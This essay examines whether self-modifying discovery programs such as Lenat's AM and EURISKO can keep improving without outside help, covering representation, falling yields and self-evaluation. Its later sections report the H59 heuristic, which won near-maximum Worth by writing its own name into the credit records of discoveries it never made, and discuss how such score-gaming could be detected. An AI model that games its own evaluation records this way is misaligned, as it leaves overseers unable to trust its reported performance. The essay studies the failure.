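# Do self-modifying heuristic discovery systems need external direction to keep improving?

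## What these systems are and what counts as external direction

A discovery system is a computer program that proposes new concepts, designs or conjectures and keeps those that score well by some measure. It searches using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try, what to avoid or what looks valuable. They don't guarantee a right answer. In most such programs, people write the heuristics beforehand and the program doesn't change them. A self-modifying discovery system can also change the rules or code it uses to search, so a good run may produce a better search procedure as well as discoveries.

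The standard example is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat, then a computer scientist at Stanford University. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* (1983) dates the idea to 1976 and describes work in set theory, Lisp programming, chip design and several other subjects, along with the fleet designs that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. Such successes then stopped, and people still disagree about why. The disagreement is topical again because programs built around language models now rewrite their own code. Can such a system keep improving with what it has, or does it need something from outside, and if so, what?

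### The improvement loop

All of these programs repeat some version of the same cycle. They propose a candidate, test it, score the result, keep the candidate if the score is good enough, and use the candidates they kept to generate new ones.

*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) uses prime numbers to show how far a single heuristic can lead. The heuristic is to take a known function, pick out some extreme values, and study the inputs that produce them. If the function lists a number's divisors, very short lists are extreme values, which suggests four new concepts: numbers with no divisors, with one, with two and with three. The program tests these concepts by sorting the numbers from 1 to 1,000 into four sets. The first two sets are too small to be of interest. Every number in the fourth set turns out to be a perfect square whose square root is a prime, and the primes make up the third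 set. This unexpected connection gives the program good reason to keep "prime" and build later definitions on it.

To be useful in such a search, a heuristic needs conditions that limit when it applies. Without them, the advice to compose two operations and study the result would give the program too many candidates, and Lenat called it explosive. His usable version applies only when both operations are already rated highly and the outputs of one overlap heavily with the inputs of the other. It also requires either a known conjecture linking the two operations or a second overlap in the opposite direction.

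Lenat's first program of this kind was AM (1976). It began with about 100 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, and it reached number theory before the share of useful results fell. It added new concepts but never changed its heuristics. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) divides the discovery cycle into steps. The first four roughly describe AM: gather data about whatever is new, look for regularities, form and test hypotheses, and define new terms that shorten the useful hypotheses. The cycle then repeats. Lenat added two more steps for EURISKO. The program should occasionally abstract new heuristics from its experience and, more rarely, extend or replace its representation, the language in which it writes concepts and heuristics. Heuristics were to guide all six steps.

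Lenat described a heuristic as compact hindsight, a record of what would have helped in past situations. As a search moves into new areas, it meets situations less and less like those, so he expected any fixed set of heuristics to yield fewer useful discoveries over time. On his view, a program that can change its heuristics corrects this decline itself. It can pause its search for concepts, look for heuristics that suit the new area, and then resume. When new heuristics also become hard to find, it can change its representation.

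The same freedom makes mistakes more harmful. With fixed rules, a bad candidate wastes little more than the time spent on it, but a bad heuristic that survives its test shapes later proposals, and in some designs it can also alter the scoring. Heuristics also take more work to test. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since the only way to try out a heuristic may be to generate a dozen concepts with it and test those.

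### How EURISKO worked

EURISKO kept its knowledge in records that Lenat called units, one for each concept or heuristic. Each unit consisted of slots, which were named fields that held values. The unit EnergyGun, for instance, described a weapon in the wargame. Its IsA slot classified it as both an offensive and a defensive type of weapon, its Generalizations slot pointed to the unit Weapon, and its MyCreator slot held Lenat's name. Most slots held the names of other units, so a new fact about weapon types in general could be added to one unit and would apply to EnergyGun without anyone editing the EnergyGun unit. Each kind of slot also had its own unit, so EURISKO could add a new kind of slot just by creating a unit for it.

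EURISKO recorded how useful things had been as numbers from 0 to 1,000. Its EnergyGun unit had two of these numbers. Worth measured how useful energy guns are on a ship, and it had fallen from 500 to 100 after many simulated battles in which enough armour made ships immune to them. MyWorth measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO as a piece of data, including such things as how little computing time it had wasted and how many changes to it had proved useful. It had fallen from 500 to 400 after the program spent time on analogies with other weapons and got little from them. For heuristics, Lenat refers simply to Worth.

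Heuristics had the same format. Lenat wrote out one of AM's heuristics slot by slot. It applies to predicates, which are functions that return only true or false. Some slots hold its conditions: the program has just finished a task about a predicate P, P returns true less than 5% as often as the average predicate, and at least ten seconds of processor time remain. Other slots hold its actions, which add a task to look for more general versions of P, lower P's Worth by 10%, halve the Worth of P's special cases, and raise the Worth of P's generalizations by 20%. Further slots record past results, including a good one that relaxed "these two sets are equal" into "these two sets have the same number of members", and a bad one, "these two sets have the same first element". The heuristic also had its own Worth, which was 600.

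The program ran three nested cycles, each of which selected something, worked on it and reviewed what happened. The outermost cycle chose a topic, such as number theory, games or device physics. The program could spend anywhere from minutes to, rarely, days of processor time on a topic, and each topic had its own agenda, a ranked list of tasks.

The middle cycle chose a task from that agenda, such as finding some prime numbers that are also palindromes. Every task came with reasons for doing it, which could become outdated, so EURISKO recalculated the top task's rating before starting it and put the task back in the list if the rating had dropped below that of the next one. It then gathered the heuristics attached to the concept in question or to any generalization of it, which kept the number under consideration small. It also assembled a procedure for running them to suit the circumstances.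 If resources were short, for instance, it checked early whether each heuristic had enough time and memory to run. A task that failed usually went back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

The innermost cycle ran one heuristic at a time, typically for about a minute. It checked the heuristic's conditions, carried out its actions, and logged the time and memory used and any new units created.

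Heuristics in this design can work on other heuristics as well as on mathematics or ships, because every heuristic is a unit with slots and some heuristics inspect and change units. In one of Lenat's examples, the program should lower the expected worth of f if the results of performing f have always been worthless. In another, it should consider creating more specialized versions of f if the results are only occasionally useful. Here f can be a mathematical operation such as composition or a heuristic such as "draw a diagram". It can even be the second rule itself, since that rule is only sometimes useful.

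This happened in practice. A heuristic that Lenat labels R26 looked for concepts in which a normally dull slot had become more interesting than a normally important one, and proposed a variant with the dull slot's content in the important slot. R26 was slow and tended to trigger a lot of further work. When EURISKO applied R26 to R26, it produced a version with an extra condition that let it fire only if there was plenty of processor time before the next task. The new version gained Worth, the original lost it, and EURISKO eventually archived the original.

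"Meta-heuristic" usually means a heuristic that creates, changes, ranks or deletes other heuristics. In EURISKO, it describes a job that a heuristic may do rather than a separate class of rule, because Lenat saw no advantage in making that distinction. But EURISKO later defined the set of rules that could operate on other rules, and kept the definition because those rules usually took much longer on heuristics than on ordinary concepts. Lenat reports this with some amusement as unfortunate for his philosophy.

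EURISKO could change its own heuristics and kinds of slot. Its three cycles also existed as units, so on paper it could rewrite them too, but Lenat says that its attempts to modify its own control code always ended in bugs. He also had to protect a small body of code from modification. Greiner, a Stanford colleague who helped build the language underneath the program, writes in an unpublished draft, *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), that essentially everything in EURISKO was explicit and easy to modify. He adds that users then made almost all the significant changes, though the project expected the program to take over some of this work soon. The fact that a program's rules can be changed is therefore little evidence of how many changes the program makes itself. Greiner also presents a long conversation in which EURISKO restructures its own knowledge while talking with a chip designer, but he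 labels it imaginary.

### Five kinds of external direction

External direction is anything the loop needs but does not produce. There are at least five kinds, and EURISKO received some of each.

People can correct the system while it runs. During the fleet work, Lenat reviewed the results about every twelve hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. In number theory he edited concepts by hand, replacing a valid but slow factoring method with a fast one.

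The system also needs an evaluator, something that determines whether a change was an improvement. In the fleet work, this was a simulated battle under the game's published rules, and each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Such an evaluator is easy to overlook because it needs no attention once built, but it still comes from outside the system and limits what the system can find. Lenat gives the example of a program that experiments in a simulation of Newtonian physics. It may discover Newton's laws or a reformulation of them, but never relativity, because the simulated world is not relativistic. Mathematics was a less clear case. EURISKO's own criteria picked out the interesting concepts and people confirmed the choices afterwards, but people had also supplied the first criteria. Where no simulation exists, a human expert can assess each result. An expert who only judges the results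 is acting as an evaluator, but one who starts to edit the heuristics is correcting the run.

A third kind of external direction is supplying problems. Someone gave EURISKO the broad problem of games by selecting that topic with a cursor, but the program generated many of the smaller problems itself. The unit for playing a fleet battle had no examples, so a general heuristic added the task of finding some, and that task led to all the designing and fighting that followed. The tournament organisers unintentionally gave the program another broad problem when they changed the rules for 1982.

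The system also starts with a representation and an initial set of rules. For the wargame, Lenat added 146 units by hand, wrote three new heuristics for managing simulations, and supplied a starting fleet that looked reasonable. The representation matters because it determines what a small change can do. Changing one word in a well-chosen slot may produce a sensible variant of a heuristic, while the same change in the middle of a page of code will probably break the code. EURISKO developed part of its representation itself, and Lenat counted about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

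The last kind of external input is more computing power or a stronger underlying model. EURISKO's fleet designs took 1,300 hours of processor time on a Xerox workstation, and its search for chip designs took about ten times as long. EURISKO had no learned model, but some programs are built around a language model that is often frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the program around it is rewritten. If someone then swaps in a newer model and the results improve, that improvement came from outside the loop, however much the program has rewritten in the meantime.

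A system can have any of these kinds of direction without the others, so "it needs external direction" can be true of one kind and false of another. A program that searches for proofs and submits each attempt to a proof checker might run for years without human correction and still depend entirely on the checker, and perhaps on people to suggest theorems. Another program might pose all its own problems but need a person to clear out the bad rules every morning. One person might call EURISKO autonomous because it generated its own tasks, and another might call it directed because Lenat weeded out bad heuristics, without the two disagreeing about any fact.

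The timing of external direction also matters. Lenat entered the 146 units once, at the start of a subject, but he removed bad heuristics day after day. A system that needs only good starting material can in principle keep improving unattended, although that material can become less useful over time, as AM's fixed heuristics did. If a system needs someone to remove bad heuristics every day, it will falter when that person stops.

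Showing that a system needed help also requires comparing how it does with and without that help. Lenat describes the fleet work only with his corrections in place, so his account shows that EURISKO received help but not that it needed it. He writes that some of the flaws he caught would have wasted inordinate amounts of time before EURISKO corrected them. If he is right, human correction and computing time were partly interchangeable, and the same program might count as needing a person on a slow machine but not on a fast one. The claim about wasted time is Lenat's own estimate, and it covers only flaws that the program would have found eventually.

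### Four ways improvement ends

A plateau is a stretch in which further cycles bring little or no measured improvement, though improvement may resume afterward. Lenat observed that a developing field often seems to stagnate until a burst of discovery opens up new things to do. He therefore made EURISKO stay with a topic for long periods, because a program that leaves at the first lull will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. Improvement can also end for good in at least four ways, and a chart of results over time may look the same for all of them.

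The loop may keep proposing and testing candidates while the hit rate, the share that turn out to be useful, falls until the search is no longer worth running. AM ended this way. The lowest workable hit rate depends on how long a test takes. If each test takes time t and the hit rate is h, a useful find takes t/h on average. In chip design, Lenat found about one interesting device in every 500 plausible candidates, which was workable, and he judged that one in a billion would have put the task out of reach in the 1980s. If a test took one minute, the first rate would produce a find about every eight hours and the second about every 1,900 years. Faster machines reduce t, so they can revive a search that stopped for this reason, but only if h has not fallen by a larger factor.

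The score may stop tracking value while still looking good or even rising. One of EURISKO's early heuristics, H59, climbed almost to the maximum Worth because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. The program's records alone would have shown a great success, and a person had to read the heuristic to see the problem. In general, detecting this failure requires comparing the score with a second measure that the loop cannot influence.

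A system may stop improving because it has nothing left to try. In one run, EURISKO split its games agenda and gave the Traveller fleet game used in the tournaments an agenda of its own. That agenda shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and days later EURISKO merged it back into the general one. An agenda may empty because the subject holds nothing more of interest or because the heuristics are unable to generate the next question about it. One way to tell which is to give the system a new question in the same subject and see whether it makes progress.

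A program may also stop because people lose funding, change jobs or become interested in something else, and no longer run it. This kind of stop is no evidence about what the loop would have done next. Lenat ends his account with plans to enter a new fleet in July 1983 and do more work on three-dimensional chips, so he describes no stopping point.

Telling the four apart requires the hit rate over time, an independent check on the score, the state of the agenda and a record of what the people were doing. Even then, they can overlap. For example, a score that rewards the wrong thing will fill the system with worthless heuristics, which will generate worthless candidates, so a scoring fault will show up in the records as a falling hit rate.

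## How new heuristics are generated and why the yield falls

A hit rate can also fall when nothing is wrong with the scoring. Lenat came to believe this happened in AM as the definitions it worked on grew longer. If he is right, the problem was how AM generated candidates, and better scoring would only have rejected more of them.

### How AM made new concepts

AM stored each mathematical concept with a piece of code in Lisp, the programming language Lenat used. The code was a test that returned true for examples of the concept and false for everything else. The test for a set of sets was very short:

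```
(lambda (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
                 (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

The procedure checks that an object s passes the test for a set, and that each of its elements does too.

When a heuristic called for a more general version of this concept, AM edited the code. For instance, it could replace "Set" with "List" in both places, which gave a test for lists whose elements are all lists. AM then treated the new test as the definition of a similar but broader concept, stored it in a new record, and might later look for examples and patterns. This edit produced something meaningful, but the procedure did not guarantee that. AM could determine whether an edit had defined anything of interest only by running the new code.

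AM's other edits were also general operations on programs, such as unwinding a loop, composing two functions, removing an argument or substituting one function for another. Lenat concluded that AM had really searched among short Lisp tests, many of which happened to define useful mathematics, rather than among mathematical concepts. He credits AM's success partly to John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and the logician Alonzo Church, whose notation for functions it borrows. Because of these origins, common mathematical functions take very little code in Lisp, so a program that makes small changes to short expressions will often land on a good one, even if it knows little about the subject. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, an early summary of AM, reports that the program rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour. Lenat writes that Lisp's role makes this success look much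 more like a fluke.

The advantage faded as AM built new concepts out of the ones it had just made. Definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits produced useful concepts less often. This is probably because a longer definition has more parts that a careless change can break. The number of possible expressions also grows very quickly with length, so a smaller share of those within reach of an edit are likely to be useful.

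Lenat lists four things, any of which would have helped:

- new editing operations, which he thought would rarely turn up
- new heuristics to guide the edits, so that the program relied less on luck
- a new representation, with different slots or different programming primitives, in which the definitions were short again
- a human expert working alongside the program

EURISKO began as an attempt to find new heuristics, and Lenat says he didn't consider changing the representation until 1979. By 1983, though, he rated the new representation and the human partner as the most powerful and plausible of the four. He set the human partner aside because the fields EURISKO explored, such as three-dimensional chips and the fleet game, had no experts yet. The lack of experts is a reason to work without a partner in those fields, but it isn't evidence that a program can keep improving without one.

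### Splitting heuristics into slots

In 1976, Lenat tried to get new heuristics by having AM's heuristics operate on each other, as they had on mathematical concepts. The results were repeatedly terrible. Each heuristic looked like a structured record, but nearly all of its content was in two slots, IF for conditions and THEN for actions. Each of these slots contained a large block of Lisp, often more than a page long. Lisp also lacked the natural connection to heuristics that it had to mathematics. Editing a useful heuristic almost always produced a useless and often harmful one.

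A hypothetical example shows how sharply length can reduce the chance that a block of code survives an edit. Suppose each line has a 0.9 chance of still making sense afterward, independently of the other lines. A 3-line block then has about a 73% chance of surviving (0.9³), and a 60-line block about 0.2% (0.9⁶⁰). The program would need about 1.4 attempts for every short block that survived and more than 550 for every long one. On the same assumption, the chance of survival for a definition like those in AM would fall from 81% at two lines to 7% at 25. The 0.9 figure doesn't come from Lenat's data, real lines of code aren't independent, and code that survives may still be worthless. But under the independence assumption, any fixed chance below 1 gives an exponential fall with length.

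Lenat solved this by breaking up the blocks. He looked through the IF and THEN slots for code that many heuristics shared. For instance, many printed something near the end of their run, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing commands into it, and put their shared details into the slot's definition. He repeated this for other categories of tests and actions until no heuristic had a general IF or THEN slot left. The average block of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Lenat reports that the old editing operations again produced a high percentage of good heuristics.

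Each edit now changes only one small part of a heuristic, so this works even if the heuristic isn't twenty times shorter overall. A program can also tell from a slot's name what its contents should look like, and can pick an edit that makes sense there. Code in ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, is always a series of calls that create units, usually by copying an existing unit with some changes, and it should take about ten seconds per unit. The benefit depends on dividing the code in the right places. If the contents of one slot rely on the exact contents of five others, an edit to one can still break all six.

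Lenat describes the general problem as a mismatch in granularity. Editing operations that work well on two-line pieces of code will do badly on units that hold three enormous pieces. Operations such as composing or weakening are much the same in every field, so nearly all the adjustment has to come from the representation. He concludes that a suitable representation is even more necessary than new heuristics, and that good heuristics may not be enough to make up for a serious mismatch.

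Lenat's evidence that the slots improved the yield is weaker than his argument for them. He gives the length of the code before and after the change but doesn't count the good and bad heuristics at each stage. He also changed much else in the program during the six years of work, so the slots may not account for all of the improvement.

### What EURISKO found in mathematics

Lenat started EURISKO's mathematical work with the same set theory concepts he had given AM. He replaced most of AM's 243 heuristics with 50 more general ones, which he had worked out with the AI researchers W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon. The system held about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours of running, it evaluated another 1,000 and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected these agreed. The 200 included 11 heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot. One candidate in five was worth keeping,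 and about one in ninety was a useful heuristic.

Lenat says that EURISKO spent about a quarter of its time generating awful concepts, which was a little better than AM, and another quarter trying to make new heuristics and slots. If that split held throughout the 500 hours, the 18 useful heuristics and slots took about seven hours each on average.

One of the heuristics is to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function if the program will use it even once. EURISKO derived this from its work with multiplication, which is fast, and its inverse, finding all the factorizations of a number, which is slow. The program had spent longer on factoring than it would have needed to search for a better method. The heuristic is good, but it applies to any subject with functions. Lenat reports with regret that EURISKO devised no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

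Lenat offers two explanations. Elementary mathematics may have little left to find because so many able people have already searched it, or he may have organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge in too rigid and traditional a way. The first problem would call for someone outside the system to supply a new subject, and the second for a new representation. EURISKO did better with fleets and chips, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because both subjects were new and both had representations built for them. Lenat proposes that discovery programs suit unexplored fields, but he admits that the argument is circular, because he drew the rule from the same successes and failures that he uses it to explain.

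Trivial and repeated concepts also lower the yield. Three of the new slots, If-Constant, If-Identity and If-Unchanged, were conditions for cases in which a new function always returned the same value, returned its input, or did the same thing as the function it came from. EURISKO needed these slots because such cases were so common. Many of its other new concepts were also equivalent to ones it already had. To catch them, the program compared the slots that defined each concept. For instance, it ignored the order of conditions joined by AND, and ran two procedures on the same inputs to see whether the answers matched. Shorter pieces of code can reduce the number of broken candidates, but they don't prevent repeats, and the number of concepts a program can repeat grows as it finds more.

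### Edits to EURISKO's own code

Lenat also gave EURISKO units for 200 common functions of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp it ran in. The functions included EQ, which checks whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL, which checks whether they have the same structure. After collecting examples, EURISKO correctly conjectured that EQ is a special case of EQUAL. One of its heuristics then suggested trying EQ first whenever the program called EQUAL, in case this saved time. To Lenat's surprise, it did, because Interlisp had a small bug that made EQUAL slow on identical objects. The discovery led to an immediate fix.

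EURISKO then tried swapping the two functions in its own code. Most replacements of EQ by EQUAL were useless, most replacements of EQUAL by EQ caused bugs, and a few of the changes were improvements. It had similar trouble when it generalized tests by dropping some of the conditions joined by AND. In Lisp, AND sometimes means "do these in order", and a later condition may rely on an earlier one. EURISKO turned these errors into the heuristic that dropping conditions is likely to work only when their order doesn't matter.

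Lenat compares a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, in which a random change nearly always causes an error. EURISKO's successes in programming all involved functions that he had coded as units, with their parts divided among slots.

Even in a well-divided heuristic, an edit can be legal and achieve nothing. EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 successfully many times, so another heuristic led it to try making H12 more general. H12 had a slot called If-Potentially-Relevant, a quick check that decides whether the full conditions are worth testing. EURISKO replaced the AND in this slot with OR. The new version passed the quick check much more often, but it passed the full conditions no more often than before. The quick check also took about as long as before, so EURISKO deleted the new version.

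The program then generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Among them were rules never to replace AND with OR in an If slot, never to generalize the If-Potentially-Relevant slot, and never to change the main connective in any slot. EURISKO treated all of these as probably too extreme, so it gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how each performed. It eventually kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of the one about If-Potentially-Relevant. The loop had corrected the way it generated heuristics without human intervention. It could express these rules because its representation already distinguished slots and connectives.

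Slots weren't enough to make EURISKO's control code safe to edit. Edits always led to bugs, which Lenat blames on an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. The control code may also be unusually ill-suited to trial and error, because a mistake there can disable the cycle that would have detected it.

### Random and guided mutation

Lenat's work on simulated evolution compares blind and guided changes most directly. Simulated animals competed, and the fittest produced mutated offspring. EURISKO looked for changes that tended to occur together in improved animals, then made future mutations of one trait more likely to alter the other as well. One such pair linked a weaker ability to defend in combat with greater sensitivity to nearby predators.

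With these heuristics, an animal could acquire several matching changes in one generation, such as thicker and whiter fur, a thicker layer of fat and smaller ears. Lenat reports that the simulated animals progressed quickly under guided mutation and hardly at all under random mutation, though his summary gives no rates.

Another example with invented numbers shows why the difference could be large. Suppose an improvement requires four traits to change together, and each changes in the right way in one birth out of ten. If random mutation changes each trait independently, the combination appears about once in 10,000 births. If, whenever one trait changes in the right way, each of the other three also does so with probability 0.8, the combination appears about once in 20 births.

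EURISKO learned the pairings it used as guidance from animals that had already improved, so it needed some successes first. A pairing learned in a cold climate may also mislead the program in a warm one. The traits themselves were a ready-made set of parameters that the program could change separately. The result therefore fits Lenat's view that heuristics can raise the yield a great deal once the representation suits the edits, but it doesn't show that heuristics can make up for an unsuitable representation.

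### The dispute over why AM worked

In *AM*, Lenat (1976) presented the program's work as a heuristic search through mathematics. The explanation that gave so much of the credit to Lisp came later, after other researchers had begun to question what the program's results meant.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) use the program AM as an example of a wider problem. They argue that much AI research builds large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content isn't always clear, which gives later researchers no stable base to build on. They find AM's performance impressive but its techniques obscure. If readers can't tell which parts of the program produced its discoveries, they also can't tell which part stopped working when the yield fell.

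Lenat agreed with the plea for better reporting. He maintained that AM's control structure worked as he had described it, but said he had described the individual rules in too little detail. Some rules he had listed separately were a single block in the program, so the 243 heuristics corresponded to about 150 pieces of code, some of them very big.

Lenat and Brown offer a fuller answer in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published in the same issue of the journal. They still treat heuristics as AM's source of guidance, but they give representation a crucial role in forming theories. They also ask where the meaning of a machine-made concept lies. Their account supplies some of the theoretical content that AM's critics had found missing. But it came years after the program ran, and because it was fitted to a known result, it needs to be tested on something new.

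Such tests were slow to come. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, observes that very little later work had built on AM and that its behaviour had been hard to replicate or extend. Readers can now at least examine the code. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame shares source files recovered from a Stanford archive and warns that one of them is much newer than the rest.

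Kenneth Haase, a researcher at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, made the most serious early attempt to rebuild the program. Haase (1986) reports in *Discovery Systems* that the first version of his program, Cyrano, kept most of EURISKO's control structure and representation and duplicated about half of AM's reported performance. He doesn't say how much of the shortfall came from gaps in Lenat's descriptions and how much from his own unfinished program.

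Haase thinks Lenat and Brown's explanation is right but incomplete. He calls a representation tight if small changes to the written form usually make meaningful changes to what it defines. Lisp gave AM a tight representation at the start, but AM then built on concepts it had defined itself, and these needed to be as easy to work with as the originals. Multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting definitions, and the function that lists a number's divisors was five away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Haase is more impressed that AM defined numbers and primes, because those concepts gave it something to concentrate on next.

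A discovery program has to concentrate its search because there are so many possible combinations. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, points out that a fixed stock of concepts allows a manageable number of combinations, but the number explodes once the program can combine its own results. If a program starts with 100 concepts and has one way of combining two of them in order, it can make 10,000 new ones. If it keeps them all and combines those in pairs, it can make 100 million. Each cycle therefore has to end with a few concepts that the next can build on.

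AM's route to numbers shows how this can fail. It depended on a heuristic called CANONIZE, which took two ways of comparing objects, p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the looser of the two. It then looked for a function f that satisfied this condition:

p₁(x, y) is true exactly when p₂(f(x), f(y)) is true.

AM applied it to lists, with "has the same size as" as the looser comparison and "is equal to" as the stricter one. AM found a function that replaces every element of a list with the symbol T. For example, (a b c) and (x y z) are different lists of the same size, and the function turns both into (T T T). Lists made only of Ts behave like whole numbers, and Lenat named them "Numbers". All of AM's more significant discoveries came after this step.

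CANONIZE never worked again. Haase found that it recognised only a handful of groupings, which came from simple changes to lists such as reordering or deleting elements. It could find no further groupings in a list made entirely of Ts. AM also kept no explicit record that it had just grouped all lists by size, so its other heuristics could not use that fact.

Haase draws two requirements from this. A program should record what it finds in a form that later steps can use, and whatever creates its concepts should also accept them as input. One AM heuristic meets both requirements. It looks for two classes that partly overlap and defines their intersection, which is itself a class. Haase says that AM found the primes this way, after noticing that some factorizations are pairs. In Lenat's own illustration, AM reaches the primes by examining extreme values instead. Published accounts thus credit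 AM's best-known discovery to different heuristics, which gives some support to Ritchie and Hanna.

If Lenat is right that length is the problem, the yield should fall gradually as definitions grow. If Haase is right that the program makes concepts it can't build on, a line of discovery can stop at once, however short the code is. For example, a list of identical symbols is about as simple as a definition can be, but CANONIZE still couldn't build on it. AM may well have had both problems.

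Cyrano's later design is meant to rule out the dead ends in advance. Haase gave up EURISKO's slots and arranged all concepts as types, from general to specific. The program makes a new type by combining existing ones, so the same operations can always take the result as input. Instead of using CANONIZE, it sorts objects into explicit groups, such as all lists with five elements, and applies existing operations to those groups. Joining two lists then becomes addition. Haase expected the program to sort these groups into further groups, which could lead it to arithmetic with remainders.

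In 1987 that was still an expectation. Haase could generate new groupings easily, but he wrote that Cyrano had not yet advanced far enough for him to learn from it how to choose among them. An early filter tested each grouping on a random sample and rejected it if the groups overlapped so much that they distinguished little. Haase also still saw a need for heuristics that revise other heuristics. His two requirements can keep the cycle running, but most of the directions they allow produce nothing useful.

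### Who supplied the representation

People supplied most of what AM needed to discover arithmetic. McCarthy designed Lisp, the language AM was written in, for other purposes. Lenat gave AM the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Adding 3 and 3 requires two copies of the same number, which a set can't hold, so bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to an arithmetic operation. For this reason, Lenat himself says that AM's discovery of arithmetic has little significance. Lenat also recognised lists of Ts as numbers and named them.

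EURISKO did add to its own representation. In chip design, its Parts slot at first held only a few entries, but later devices had dozens of parts and sometimes hundreds. One heuristic was to split any slot whose average number of entries was three times the average for all slots. Another gave ways to divide the contents, such as by format or by use. EURISKO replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions, wires and so on, and existing heuristics could then produce specialized versions for the new slots. It later suggested splitting the Terminals slot too. Lenat says the program seldom did this, but he considered it one of the most important things it could do in the long run.

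The program subdivided Parts and Terminals, which were existing slots. The new conditions it added in mathematics went somewhat further but still fitted a format that Lenat had designed. People made the larger changes, from two blocks of code to dozens of slots and then from slots to Haase's types, after studying why a program was failing. Lenat considered the first of these changes only after about three years of bad results.

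Lenat also warned that EURISKO would eventually thrash, working hard to little effect, unless its set of slots kept growing. If the program can add slots as fast as its definitions lengthen, people may have to supply a good representation only once. Otherwise, they will have to step in each time the code outgrows the slots. Testing this would require comparing hit rates over time in two long runs, one in which EURISKO could add slots and one in which it couldn't. Lenat reports only totals from runs in which EURISKO could add slots.

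## How a system judges its own changes and how the judging fails

Even with a good representation, many of the heuristics a program generates are useless, so it needs a way to recognise the ones worth keeping. Lenat checked EURISKO's fleet results only about once every twelve hours of machine time. Between checks, the program did its own judging and recorded the outcome as Worth.

### How Worth rose and fell

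EURISKO judged new design rules for its fleets quite carefully. After each simulated battle, Lenat writes, it compared the two fleets and proposed many general rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner. If the winning fleet had more ships and thicker armour, for instance, either could explain the win. EURISKO first checked the candidate rules against records of earlier battles, which was fast. If several rules survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then made them fight. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. EURISKO then kept all the rules involved, but at a slightly lower Worth, and tried a very different design.

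The Worth of a weapon changed more crudely, falling when ships carrying it lost, whatever the cause. Energy guns lost Worth because nearly all ships soon had armour that stopped their fire. From these losses, EURISKO produced the heuristic that a weapon that can't hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Energy guns do miss everything at long range, but Lenat says this wasn't their main problem, though he still considered the heuristic a good one. EURISKO had scored energy guns correctly but explained the score wrongly. Because Worth is a single number, it doesn't show whether the explanation for a score is right.

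Other things being equal, EURISKO also favored heuristics with higher Worth when choosing what to run next. Very general methods, such as generating candidates and testing them all, had low Worth because few of these methods had ever produced anything useful. This preference directed computing time to heuristics with good records, but it also gave a heuristic with an undeservedly high score more chances to run.

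To reward the right heuristic, the program has to identify which one was responsible. In Lenat's (1981) log of a EURISKO run, a task to find examples of perfect squares has a priority of 825, a written reason and a CreditTo field containing the label H7. Heuristic H7 would presumably be rewarded if the task went well.

AM had also kept records of this sort. According to Greiner, it stored the reasons for its actions with the results, and could use them to assess its methods by their success rates. But it could neither examine nor change its built-in procedure for computing how interesting a concept was, which Greiner lists among AM's limitations. EURISKO's designers removed this limitation by letting heuristics inspect and change nearly everything in the program, including the credit records.

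### The heuristic that took credit for other discoveries

The heuristic H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999 by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable new conjecture. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement, but couldn't see what it was doing so well until they monitored it closely.

In Johnson's version (*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 1984), the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots. The accounts differ on whether it put its name on conjectures as they appeared or on existing concepts, but in both it made no discoveries of its own.

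A heuristic could take credit for discoveries it hadn't made without anything like an intention to cheat. Heuristics gained Worth from the valuable discoveries recorded under their names, and those names were ordinary data in slots that heuristics could edit. Any variation that happened to write its own name in the right place would therefore gain Worth just as a useful variation would. It would also do so much faster, since changing a slot takes almost no time and finding a good conjecture can take hours.

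EURISKO caught its mistake with H12 by itself, but nothing in Lenat's account suggests that the faulty version could alter the evidence against it. H59 did alter the records that EURISKO would have used to assess it, so a search for the most productive heuristic would have returned H59.

A different test could have exposed H59 automatically, by switching it off for a while and counting the valuable conjectures that still appeared. The count would have stayed about the same, because H59 only changed which heuristics got credit for discoveries. Lenat doesn't describe any such test, and it would have missed a slightly different heuristic that raised the Worth of the conjectures themselves.

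Some harmful heuristics are easier to catch. Johnson mentions mutant heuristics that did little except trigger themselves again and put the program into an endless loop. EURISKO kept running averages of the time and memory that each function used, so it could detect when it was in danger of looping. It used the same records to catch new heuristics whose quick preliminary check took longer than the full check it was supposed to save. Lenat says this happened many times. The computer's clock was reliable in these cases because a heuristic couldn't make itself faster by editing a slot.

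### The rule that deleted itself

Lenat describes a second failure as even stranger. During what he calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, EURISKO produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. The new heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that EURISKO eliminated, which ended the problem.

Lenat calls this lucky. If EURISKO had worked through its machine-made heuristics in random order, it would have deleted, on average, half the others before reaching this one. A heuristic's survival would have depended on its place in the queue rather than its usefulness.

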